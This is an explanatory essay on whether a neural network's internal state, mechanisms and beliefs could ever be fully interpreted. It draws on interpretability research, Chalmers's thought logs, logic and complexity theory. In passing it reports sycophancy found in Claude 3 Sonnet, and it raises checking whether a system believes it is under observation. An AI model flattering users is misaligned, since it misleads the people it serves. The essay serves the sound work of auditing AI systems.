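# Limits on interpreting everything inside a neural network: completeness, cost and the length of explanations

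## What a network's internal state is and what a complete account of it would be

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts using many examples. Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Their developers design the training and can look up every resulting number, but they mostly cannot tell what a given number is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations that produce it. How much they can explain depends partly on logic, partly on how much computation the explanation requires and partly on how much a person can read.

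### Weights and activations

Training sets the network's *weights*, which are numbers. When a user types a sentence, the network splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. The smallest part of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. With that function, a neuron that receives 2 and 3, with weights of 0.5 and −1, gets a sum of −2 and outputs 0. If the second weight were +1, it would output 4. A neuron's output is called its *activation*. The network computes new activations for every input but uses the same weights from one conversation to the next.

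Most language models are transformers, and their design makes it fairly easy to see where the numbers go. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a shared channel, the residual stream, which carries one list of numbers per token through the whole network. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it in two steps. An attention module moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons, the MLP, transforms each token's list separately:

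new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything that the layers have added so far.

A network's *internal state* is its weights together with its activations on a given input. Nobody can read it directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool to translate activations into English because activations hold rich information about the computation but are opaque as raw numbers.

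### Features and circuits

A *feature* is a pattern of activation that stands for something a person can name, such as the colour blue or a request the model should refuse. The simplest pattern would be a single neuron. Barez and colleagues would call a neuron a "blue" neuron if it is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value by hand. The last condition matters because a neuron's activation could rise and fall with the word "blue" without affecting what the model writes.

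Many neurons seem to fail this test. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features. On this view, researchers need a second tool to separate the features. The standard one is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. These patterns are often easier to name than neurons, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that they do not give a unique decomposition of a model's activity, so a full list of features would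 depend partly on who drew it up.

Superposition is still a hypothesis, and some researchers now doubt that the dictionaries are necessary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage had made a neuron fire or was random text. The results are best for strong activations, and the descriptions get less exact as the firing gets weaker. Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. If the neuron is the right unit, the list of things to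 explain is at least fixed in advance.

Some of what a network represents may also have no human name, and a list of features would omit it. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that are reusable pieces of information but lack any natural description.

A *circuit* is a part of the network said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers draw the network's computation as a graph, with arrows showing how information flows between components or features, and a circuit is a portion of that graph. One well-studied example uses two attention heads (each attention module has many, working in parallel). Suppose "Maria Lopez" has appeared once in a text and "Maria" has just appeared again. One head has already marked each token with the token before it, so "Lopez" is marked with "Maria". The other head finds the token marked "Maria" and copies it as the prediction.

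### Three things "complete" can mean

A complete record of the numbers is easy to make. Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, and give it a text of 1,000 tokens:

80 × 8,192 × 1,000 = 655,360,000

The residual stream contains about 655 million numbers, or 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Each attention head also computes a table with a row and a column for every token. With 64 heads in each layer, these tables add another 5.1 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes. The weights of a transformer of this shape, in the standard proportions, come to some 64 billion numbers and 129 gigabytes. All of this fits on an ordinary hard drive. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes the computation as "fully observable if we just knew how to look", which is fair, but knowing how to look is a large condition because none of the 655 million numbers is labelled.

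An account of all the mechanisms would explain how those numbers produce the output. Researchers call the work towards such an account reverse engineering, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) compares it to recovering the logic of a computer program from its compiled form. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: researchers take the network apart into simpler components, form hypotheses about what each one does and how they interact, and test those hypotheses, starting again if they fail.

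Their standard of success is practical. They define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Predicting behaviour on any input seems to require something close to a complete account, while correcting one unwanted behaviour may require understanding only a few components.

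Researchers have got furthest with tiny networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which describe numbers by means of waves, where a person might add and carry. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Large models are harder to explain. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model became about as good as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had left out information that GPT-4 was using. Most methods for finding circuits are also limited, because they explain the choice of a single token, and long answers contain thousands.

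Some researchers no longer think a full account is worth pursuing. It was for years the main agenda of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original aim and cites steady progress in finding simpler circuits.

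A third kind of document would list everything the system believes and aims at. Philosophers call beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes* because they are stances towards a statement. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot understand an AI system without knowing its attitudes, and that a list of active concepts is not enough to determine them. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole statement is still not enough, because a system that represents an outbreak of war could be treating it as a fact or as a goal. Chalmers is willing to speak of "models" and "goals" instead of beliefs and desires, so that the project can proceed without settling whether AI systems have minds.

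An *active attitude*, one in use at a given moment, would be in the network's activations. A *stored attitude*, one the system holds without using, would be in the weights. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is stored in this sense. A record of the activations from one conversation would therefore miss most of what a model has stored. Chalmers's proposed thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes, is an attempt at part of this list. Knowing the mechanisms would not automatically produce the list either, since someone who had traced every circuit would still have to decide which patterns count as beliefs.

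### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation or circuit matches what the network does. *Completeness* is how much of the network's state or behaviour the explanation covers. An explanation can have either without the other. Someone who says that the clock-arithmetic network adds and carries will predict all its correct answers but be wrong about everything inside it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds that a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris. This finding can be true but incomplete, because other parts of the network may retrieve the same facts, and the finding doesn't show how many do.

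Researchers measure faithfulness by altering the network. A common test for a circuit is to replace all activations outside it with neutral values and see whether the behaviour persists. Barez and colleagues call this sufficiency, and reserve the word "faithfulness" for a narrower check of whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of altering that component.

One measure of completeness is loss recovery, where loss is the model's prediction error. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 6.0 when one layer's activations are wiped out, but only to 2.4 when they are replaced with an explanation's reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers (6.0 − 2.4) / (6.0 − 2.0), or 90%, of the performance lost by wiping out the layer. This measure is generous, because a model with a layer wiped out performs so badly that even a mediocre reconstruction can score well.

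### Infinite, too expensive, too long

Barez and colleagues count incompleteness and poor scaling among "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". Whether they are right depends on the cause of these problems, and there are three quite different candidates.

A list may be infinite, like the even numbers, and no machine can print all of it, however fast it runs. A short rule, such as "every multiple of two", can still describe an infinite list, but someone has to find the rule.

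A finite answer may also take too long to compute. Suppose a charity needs forty skills, has sixty applicants with a few skills each, and wants the smallest team that covers all forty. It is easy to check whether a proposed team has every skill, but much harder to find the smallest team that does. There are 2^60 possible teams, about a billion billion, and a computer testing a billion per second would take 36 years to try them all. With ten more applicants, it would take about 37,000 years.

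Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Putting the applicants in alphabetical order is tractable. Even a slow method that compares every applicant with every other takes only about four times as long when the number of applicants doubles. The charity's problem is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Some methods are faster than trying every team, but nobody has found one fast enough to make the problem tractable. Such a method would make all those other problems tractable too, which is what P = NP means. Most computer scientists think P does not equal NP, but no one has proved this.

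These terms describe the *worst case*, the hardest instance of a given size. If one applicant has all forty skills, the charity can solve its problem in a minute. So unless P equals NP, a proof of NP-hardness rules out a tractable method that works on every instance, but the instances people meet in practice may still be easy. Finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour resembles the charity's problem, with components in place of applicants. There are hardness theorems about it, but they don't show whether trained networks resemble the worst case.

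Finally, an answer may be finite and easy to compute but too long to read. Someone who read one number a second, day and night, would need almost 21 years to read the 655 million. Words would be quicker to read, but ten words on each of the 16 million entries in the GPT-4 dictionary would still come to 160 million words, or about five years of full-time reading, and researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer.

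A faster computer reduces the time it takes to find an explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation shorter. The charity's answer can never be longer than forty names, one for each skill, so anyone could read it in a minute, however long the search took. A model produces the record of its activations in seconds, and the only obstacle is that the record is too long for anyone to get through. An account of the mechanisms is also too long, and it takes a lot of computation as well if the researcher wants the shortest account available. A list of beliefs and goals could be infinite, because a system that holds one belief may by implication hold any number of others.

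## Why a full list of a network's beliefs and goals cannot be written down

Chalmers proposes a separate program that would take in the facts about an AI system's computation (its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs), perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and print a "thought log" listing the system's beliefs and goals. Ideally the log would include every attitude the system has. Chalmers thinks this is probably impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which would make the list infinite. There is also an argument from the halting problem that no program could work out some of the entries, and one from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson that several incompatible lists could fit the same system equally well.

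### What a log would contain

Chalmers gives a short log for a chess program. The first entry is a goal, to win the game. The second is a judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, with a *credence*, or degree of belief, of 0.8. The third is another goal, to move the queen to f8, and the fourth is the move itself. Someone who knew nothing about the program's internals could read the log and see why it moved its queen.

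The format goes back to David Lewis's 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", in which he imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Each of Lewis's entries gives the attitude (belief or desire), its degree, the time, and a sentence that expresses what Karl believes or desires, with the language and context in which to read it. The chess program's entry lists a belief held to degree 0.8 at move 31 and expressed by the English sentence "Moving the queen to f8 will win." Lewis hoped to define all other attitudes in terms of belief and desire. Chalmers would also allow other attitudes, such as intention and supposition, and new notation where no English sentence captures what a system represents.

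Lewis admitted that this was not a real-life task, since nobody has all the physical facts about a brain. Chalmers treats it as a real task for neural networks, though one that may take decades, because people have nearly all the computational facts about a network.

Every line of the chess log records an active attitude. A log of stored attitudes would be much longer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely comes to mind. A log of Harry's stored attitudes would have to include that belief permanently, along with everything else he believes but isn't thinking about.

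### The "p or q" argument

Written out in steps, Chalmers's argument is:

1. The network believes some statement, p.
2. Whoever believes p also believes "p or q", whatever q is.
3. There are endlessly many statements to put in place of q.
4. So the network has endlessly many beliefs, and no log can list them all.

Suppose a network believes that Paris is the capital of France. It then also believes that Paris is the capital of France or snails can fly, that Paris is the capital of France or there are more than 1,000 stars, that Paris is the capital of France or there are more than 1,001 stars, and so on. "Or" has its logical sense here, which makes the whole statement true if at least one half is true. The statement about snails is therefore true even though snails can't fly.

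The conclusion follows from the premises, but some philosophers reject the first premise because they deny that language models believe anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that attributing beliefs to models can be a useful abstraction for predicting what they do, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. However, the premise requires only that a model have one belief, or one of the belief-like states that Chalmers is willing to accept as a substitute.

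The third premise is true of language, since sentences have no maximum length and there are infinitely many numbers. But a network can take in only a limited amount of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1000, or 10^5000, possible texts, nearly all of them gibberish. So if a network can believe only what someone could in principle ask it about, it has finitely many beliefs, and Chalmers's argument does not show that it has infinitely many. Even so, a log of that size could not be written, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

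The argument also seems to work only for beliefs, since wanting to post a letter does not imply wanting to post it or burn it. A complete log of goals might therefore be finite even if a complete log of beliefs is infinite.

### Counting the consequences of one fact

Even in a tiny world, the number of beliefs can become too large to list. Suppose there are only n yes-or-no facts, and a network believes one of them, p. Each combination of answers is a possible situation, so there are 2^n situations. Two sentences that are true in the same situations count as one statement.

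A consequence of p has to be true in every situation where p is true, which is half of them. In each of the other 2^(n−1) situations it can be either true or false, and each of these free choices doubles the number of possible consequences:

consequences of p = 2^(2^(n−1))

With two facts, p and q, the formula gives four consequences: p, "p or q", "p or not q", and the statement that is always true. The number grows very fast as more facts are added.

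| Facts | Situations | Logically distinct consequences of one fact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 64 | about 4.3 billion |
| 7 | 128 | about 18 billion billion |

Someone reading one consequence per second would need 18 hours for five facts, 136 years for six and about 585 billion years for seven. Each consequence can be written as "p or something", because any statement c that follows from p is equivalent to "p or c".

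Nearly all of this list is redundant. In a world with five facts, a network that knew all five would have 2^31 beliefs by this way of counting, or about 2.1 billion, and all of them would follow from a log of five lines. Those five lines could replace the full list, provided that the network believes whatever follows from its other beliefs.

### Believing something and being ready to believe it

Ordinary ways of talking about belief support the second premise. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), describes Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101 and fewer than a million. She would say so if asked and would be surprised to learn otherwise. But it is hard to accept that each of these beliefs is stored separately in her brain.

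Philosophers who think of beliefs as representations in the mind usually reply that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs, such as that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. She holds the rest *tacitly*, meaning that she could quickly derive them. A lecture on belief in the Gifford Archives defends a similar view, that the whole disposition of believing extends from a statement to at least its obvious consequences, and "p or q" is among the most obvious consequences of p.

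Schwitzgebel objects that quick derivation is too loose a test for belief. A number is divisible by three only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by three. But most people are only disposed to believe this about 112 until they do the sum. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished stored beliefs from mere dispositions to form beliefs in 1994. Harry has a stored belief about plaid ties that a glimpse of one is enough to bring to mind, whereas someone who has never thought about 112 has no stored belief to recall and has to work out the answer.

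The problem gets worse if a system stores both p and "not p", as a language model might after training on sources that disagree. From p it can derive "p or q", and from that and "not p" it can derive q. Since q could be any statement, a system that stores one contradiction would tacitly believe every statement.

Audi's distinction is easy to miss because the word "dispositional" has two uses. Philosophers use it for stored beliefs like Harry's, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some also use it for beliefs that the mind never separately represents. Chalmers first uses it for stored attitudes, then writes that a system that believes p arguably "dispositionally believes" p-or-q. A network's weights plausibly encode the belief that Paris is the capital of France, but it's much less plausible that they encode a separate belief that Paris is the capital of France or snails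 can fly.

Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, doubts that even people have infinitely many beliefs. A person can believe one generalisation, that the earth does not have x suns for any x above one, and be ready to believe each instance of it. Byrne thinks that being ready to believe something is different from already believing it, just as a glass that is ready to break is not yet broken. People answer at once when asked whether elephants wear pyjamas in the wild, but they tend to hesitate when asked whether they have always believed their answer.

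If Audi and Byrne are right, the "p or q" argument fails for stored beliefs. A network's limited storage is also a reason to think that its stored beliefs are finite. The 129 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example come to about a trillion bits, which cannot hold more than about a trillion independent yes-or-no entries. A list of that length would still be far too long to read.

Critics on an online forum made a related objection to Chalmers's proposal in terms of circuits. One network might have a lookup for p and general machinery for "or", so that it answers a question about "p or q" by looking up p and working out the rest. Another might have a separate lookup for "p or q". Chalmers's log would contain the same line for both networks. But if an engineer changed the first network's entry for p, its answer about "p or q" could change too, while the second network would still give the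 old answer.

On this objection, the definition leaves out the work a network has to do to get from its stored entries to an answer. Capping that work would repair the definition. The log would include only the beliefs the network can reach within a fixed number of steps, and the list would be finite because even reading a long q takes steps. But whoever writes the log would choose the cap. The main critic also doubted that talk of stored attitudes would then add anything to a description of the circuits. That seems too pessimistic, because someone who wants to know whether a system believes it is under observation wants an answer in those words, and a circuit diagram doesn't contain one.

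### Consequences that language models miss

Researchers can partly test whether a model believes the consequences of its beliefs. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse". *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) repeats the example of a model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but may be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Also in 2023, Press and colleagues described a "compositionality gap": models could answer two questions correctly and still fail a third that only required combining the answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work on the cause, which found that models often retrieved the item linking the two questions correctly but then did not use it in their higher layers.

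Chalmers describes a similar case in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change had spread to at least one consequence. But when the researchers prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

Researchers have since found ways to reduce the reversal curse. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) finds that all the remedies expose models to facts in both directions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the problem to word order in training and finds no failure to understand inverse relations. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and raised the share of reversals that a model with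 a billion weights got right from almost zero to 50%.

How a model reaches the right answer also matters for a thought log. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods that fix the reversal curse and found little evidence that the successful models used one representation of a fact for both directions. Their measurements were consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction. The English sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" states one fact, but a log of what the network stores might need two lines for it. If the network had only one of the two entries, the English sentence would overstate what it knew.

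Models still have trouble combining facts from memory. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" without writing out any reasoning. They counted a question only if the model had correctly answered each of the simpler questions it contained. Three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, combined two remembered facts correctly between 37% and 64% of the time, and chains of four or more facts at most 12% of the time. When the prompt supplied the two facts, under invented names and mixed in with decoys, the same models combined them correctly 100% of the time.

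This is close to an experimental version of Audi's distinction. The models can combine two facts when given both, so they are disposed to form the belief, but for a large share of the pairs they don't seem to hold it already. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for models trained from scratch, on what it calls arguably the simplest question of this type. Only models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half the answers right, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. These models are small by current standards, and Detkov and colleagues tested only open ones, so the strongest closed models may well do better.

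None of these results shows that a model would fail to infer "p or q" from p, which is much easier than inferring a film director's birth year. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, come closer to showing this, because one of their fifteen templates tests the step from "probably p" to "probably p or q". They measured each of 29 models' accuracy separately on questions whose right answer was "yes" and on those whose right answer was "no", and used the lower figure as its score. Across all the templates, only nine models beat chance, and most of the others favoured one answer whatever the question. The result is therefore better evidence that a model's yes-or-no answers are a poor guide to its beliefs than that it lacks those beliefs.

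Probabilities are another way to test the premise. A model should never give "p or q" a lower probability than p, because "p or q" is true whenever p is. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) included this rule among its tests and found that the leading models of the time frequently broke basic principles of probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a different rule and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold among them. Persistent errors were specific to particular items and unrelated to how long the model reasoned. By contrast, Hasan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's numerical judgements were internally coherent, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) finds that larger models pass checks on the consistency of their beliefs more often.

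So the second premise is probably false of current models as a general rule, at least for stored beliefs, which weakens the argument for an infinite list. But the same evidence also rules out the easy way to shorten the list. If a network believed everything that followed from its beliefs, the log could list a few core beliefs and readers could derive the rest by logic. If a network believes some consequences and misses others, depending on the item and the direction of the question, the writer of the log has to test them one by one, and a single fact in a six-fact world has 4.3 billion consequences.

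### The halting problem

Chalmers raises a different kind of limit in passing. Even if philosophers had a complete theory of which internal states count as which attitudes, a log-writing program would still have to determine what the network computes. Some facts about computation are *uncomputable*, meaning that no program can work them out in every case.

The standard example is the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a checker could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker's answer is "it stops", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "it runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Every program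 does either stop or run forever, so there is always a right answer, but no method can find it in every case, even on a faster computer.

Chalmers says only that this may limit interpretability, for example if a system's attitudes sometimes depend on whether a computation halts. Suppose an AI agent is told to search the whole numbers for one with a certain property and to start deleting files if it finds one. The agent will have the active goal of deleting files only if the search ends. Its present attitudes don't depend on whether the search ends, because a log could record a conditional goal, to delete the files if the number is found. The halting problem therefore seems a more serious obstacle to predicting what a system will want than to recording what it wants now.

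The halting problem is also less of an obstacle for language models than for programs in general. A single pass through a transformer takes a fixed number of steps and always stops, so the question arises only when a model runs in a loop, writing text and reading it back. Even then, a deterministic system with a fixed amount of memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, someone could run it until one or the other happened, but this could take a very long time, since a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. The halting problem is strictly uncomputable only if memory is unlimited, and on real machines the difficulty is the amount of computation it could require.

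### Several lists may fit equally well

Quine and Davidson give reasons to doubt that there is a fact about what belongs on the list, which is a separate problem from the list being infinite or uncomputable. Davidson imagined meeting a being with a wholly unfamiliar language and having to work out from its behaviour what it meant, believed and wanted. Quine had already argued that such evidence can fail to single out one interpretation. Davidson and Daniel Dennett both accepted that incompatible interpretations may sometimes be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

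*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies this to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit an AI agent equally well, the log will partly reflect choices its writer made beforehand.

Two different readings of an agent's beliefs and goals can predict the same choices. Suppose an AI agent manages a warehouse and will pay up to $10 to insure $100 of goods against theft. One reading is that it gives theft a 10% chance, since 0.1 × $100 = $10. Another is that it gives theft a 20% chance but values money half as much after a theft, since 0.2 × ½ × $100 is also $10. If it also values money one-eighth more when there is no theft, the two readings predict the same choice for every bet or insurance policy, so those choices cannot show whether the agent thinks the chance of theft is 10% or 20%.

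An interpreter can rule out the second reading by assuming that money is worth the same to the agent either way. Most people would assume this without noticing, but the agent's choices do not show that it is true. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* concludes that defenders of thought logs must either justify strict constraints like this one or give up the idea that the best interpretation of a system determines its attitudes.

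An interpreter can use more than a network's behaviour as evidence. Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about Karl, and Chalmers allows weights and activations. If an activation inside the warehouse agent rose and fell with the rate of theft and also drove the agent's decisions, that would be a reason to prefer one reading. Chalmers accepts that theories based only on how a system uses its internal states often leave many cases undecided, and notes that philosophers increasingly combine use with the information those states carry.

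Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that current tools can separate even two fairly familiar attitudes, belief and acceptance. A system *accepts* a statement when it treats it as settled for the purpose of acting without believing it, as a scientist may work within a theory without thinking it literally true. One common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict from a network's activations whether, say, a sentence is true. A successful probe may have found something like a belief, but it could also succeed if the network only accepts the sentence. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances, since a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance can vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to observe models in many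 settings as well as look inside them.

One example is a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers who probed it for black and white squares got very different results from those who probed for the current player's squares and the opponent's. Yet either description gives the same board once you know whose turn it is. Better experiments may settle cases like this one and separate belief from acceptance. Quine and Davidson make a stronger claim, which implies that competing interpretations could still fit equally well after all the evidence was in. Interpretability researchers face a similar difficulty when several circuits account for the same behaviour.

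The rival lists can be short and easy to compute. In the warehouse example, each might have only two lines, one about the chance of theft and one about the value of money. Both lists are consistent with the agent's willingness to pay $10 for insurance, so we could record that willingness in a log without choosing between them. But before we could record a belief about the chance of theft, someone would have to defend an assumption about what money is worth to the agent.

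## Ways to shorten the list and what each leaves out

Even someone who had settled on one reading of a network's beliefs and goals would still need a log of them short enough to write down. Chalmers suggests three ways to shorten it. The log could record only active attitudes, only the most significant ones, or only those that meet a criterion given in a query. Logicians who study belief use a fourth method, storing a small set of beliefs and deriving the rest when someone asks. Each method can make the log finite but leaves out something that a person checking an AI system might want to know.

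### Recording only active attitudes

The four-line chess log, from the goal of winning to the queen's move to f8, is already a log of this type. It leaves out the openings the program has learned, because they are stored but not in use.

A network computes a finite number of activations for each input, so it's hard to see how infinitely many attitudes could be active at once, but the list of active attitudes could still be very long. A program that examines a million positions before it moves arguably makes a million judgements. The chess log contains only one of them because somebody has also left out everything unimportant.

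A log of active attitudes will miss stored biases that affect what a system does without ever being active. Suppose training has given the chess program a habit of keeping its queen, so it passes over a quicker win that would give up the queen and plays to f8. It doesn't need an active desire to keep the queen, because its weights may produce lower scores for positions without one. The log would have the same four lines whether or not the program had this bias. Similarly, a system that assesses loans could turn down one group of applicants more often without any active belief or goal about that group.

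Chalmers makes a similar point about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Researchers found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was sycophantic. But a system can be sycophantic without using or even having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a character trait rather than a belief or desire. Comparing a system's behaviour across many cases seems a better way to find such a trait than reading a log of one case.

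### Keeping only the most significant attitudes

Chalmers doesn't say what scale a log should use to rank attitudes. An obvious choice is to rank each attitude by how much the system's behaviour would change without it, but this can leave out many small causes that add up.

Suppose the chess program scores moves in pawns, the usual unit in chess, and prefers the queen move to the next-best move by 0.3. Forty small considerations favour the queen move by 0.02 each, and one large consideration, the danger to the program's own king, counts against it by 0.5:

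40 × 0.02 − 0.5 = 0.3

If the log omits every consideration below 0.1, it will contain only the danger to the king. A reader would see that the program made the move, but the only consideration recorded would be one against it. The log could add a line for "forty smaller considerations, total 0.8", which would make the numbers add up, but the reader still wouldn't know what those considerations were.

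The scale also fails when attitudes are redundant. If the program has two separate reasons for thinking that the queen move wins, and either would be enough, removing only one changes nothing. Both therefore score zero, and the log omits them.

Small contributions may often be safe to ignore, as they mostly were when Goodfire's researchers switched off a model's weakest neuron activations. But that result was an average over many predictions, and someone checking for rare bad behaviour needs to know about the exceptions. Ranking also saves time only for the reader, because researchers still have to identify the attitudes and measure their effects before leaving any out.

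### Answering questions on demand

A log that answers queries doesn't need to contain a list, just as nobody needs a list of the even numbers to check that 7,316 is even. For the chess program, such a log would report a credence of 0.8 when someone asked about the queen move, and would work out a credence for "the queen move wins or snails can fly" only if someone asked for it.

This approach depends on people thinking of the right questions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that describes activations without being given a question, and its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The model seemed to keep treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies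 were still in the original languages. They find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation.

They also point out that a question can suggest its own answer. A tool asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" might give a plausible answer based on the question alone, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence.

A reliable "no" to a broader question, such as whether the chess program has any goal besides winning, would require searching through all the program's goals. The query system was supposed to avoid the need for that complete list.

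### Storing a base and deriving the rest

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (1984) distinguished the fairly small set of *explicit* beliefs an agent actually holds from an infinite set of *implicit* beliefs, which includes all the logical consequences of the explicit ones. A thought log could list the explicit beliefs and leave readers to derive the others.

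This works only if the explicit beliefs don't include all their consequences. In ordinary logic, a conclusion follows if it is true in every possible world where the premises are true, and in a possible world each statement is either true or false. Levesque's test for explicit belief uses "situations", which can leave a statement undecided or make it both true and false.

Suppose the chess program explicitly believes "my opponent will lose the rook or the bishop" and "my opponent will not lose the rook". In ordinary logic, it follows that the opponent will lose the bishop. But there is a situation in which "my opponent will lose the rook" is both true and false, which makes both beliefs true even if the opponent doesn't lose the bishop. So the program can hold both beliefs without explicitly believing that conclusion. For the same reason, a system that stores a contradiction does not explicitly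 believe everything.

However, Levesque's logic keeps "p or q". Any situation that makes p true also makes "p or q" true, so an agent that explicitly believes p also explicitly believes "p or q", and its explicit beliefs are infinite if each sentence counts separately. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* extends his work with another logic, in which an agent must be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it. A chess program with no concept of a snail would have no beliefs about snails, but it could still have infinitely many beliefs built from "or" and chess concepts. It is simpler to make the explicit beliefs a list of stored entries. Lorini and Romero do this in *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, and count whatever follows from the list as implicit.

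The base can be short, but working out what follows from it is hard, even in propositional logic, which deals only with yes-or-no facts joined by "and", "or" and "not". A base entails a statement if no combination of facts makes the base true and the statement false. With 100 facts there are 2^100 combinations, far too many to try one by one.

If the statement doesn't follow, one counterexample shows this, and a computer can quickly check a counterexample that someone supplies. There may be no comparably quick way to prove that a statement does follow. The problem is *coNP-complete*, which means that its counterexamples can be checked quickly and that it is at least as hard as every other problem with this property. A tractable method for it would also solve the charity's problem of finding the smallest team, so no such method exists unless P equals NP.

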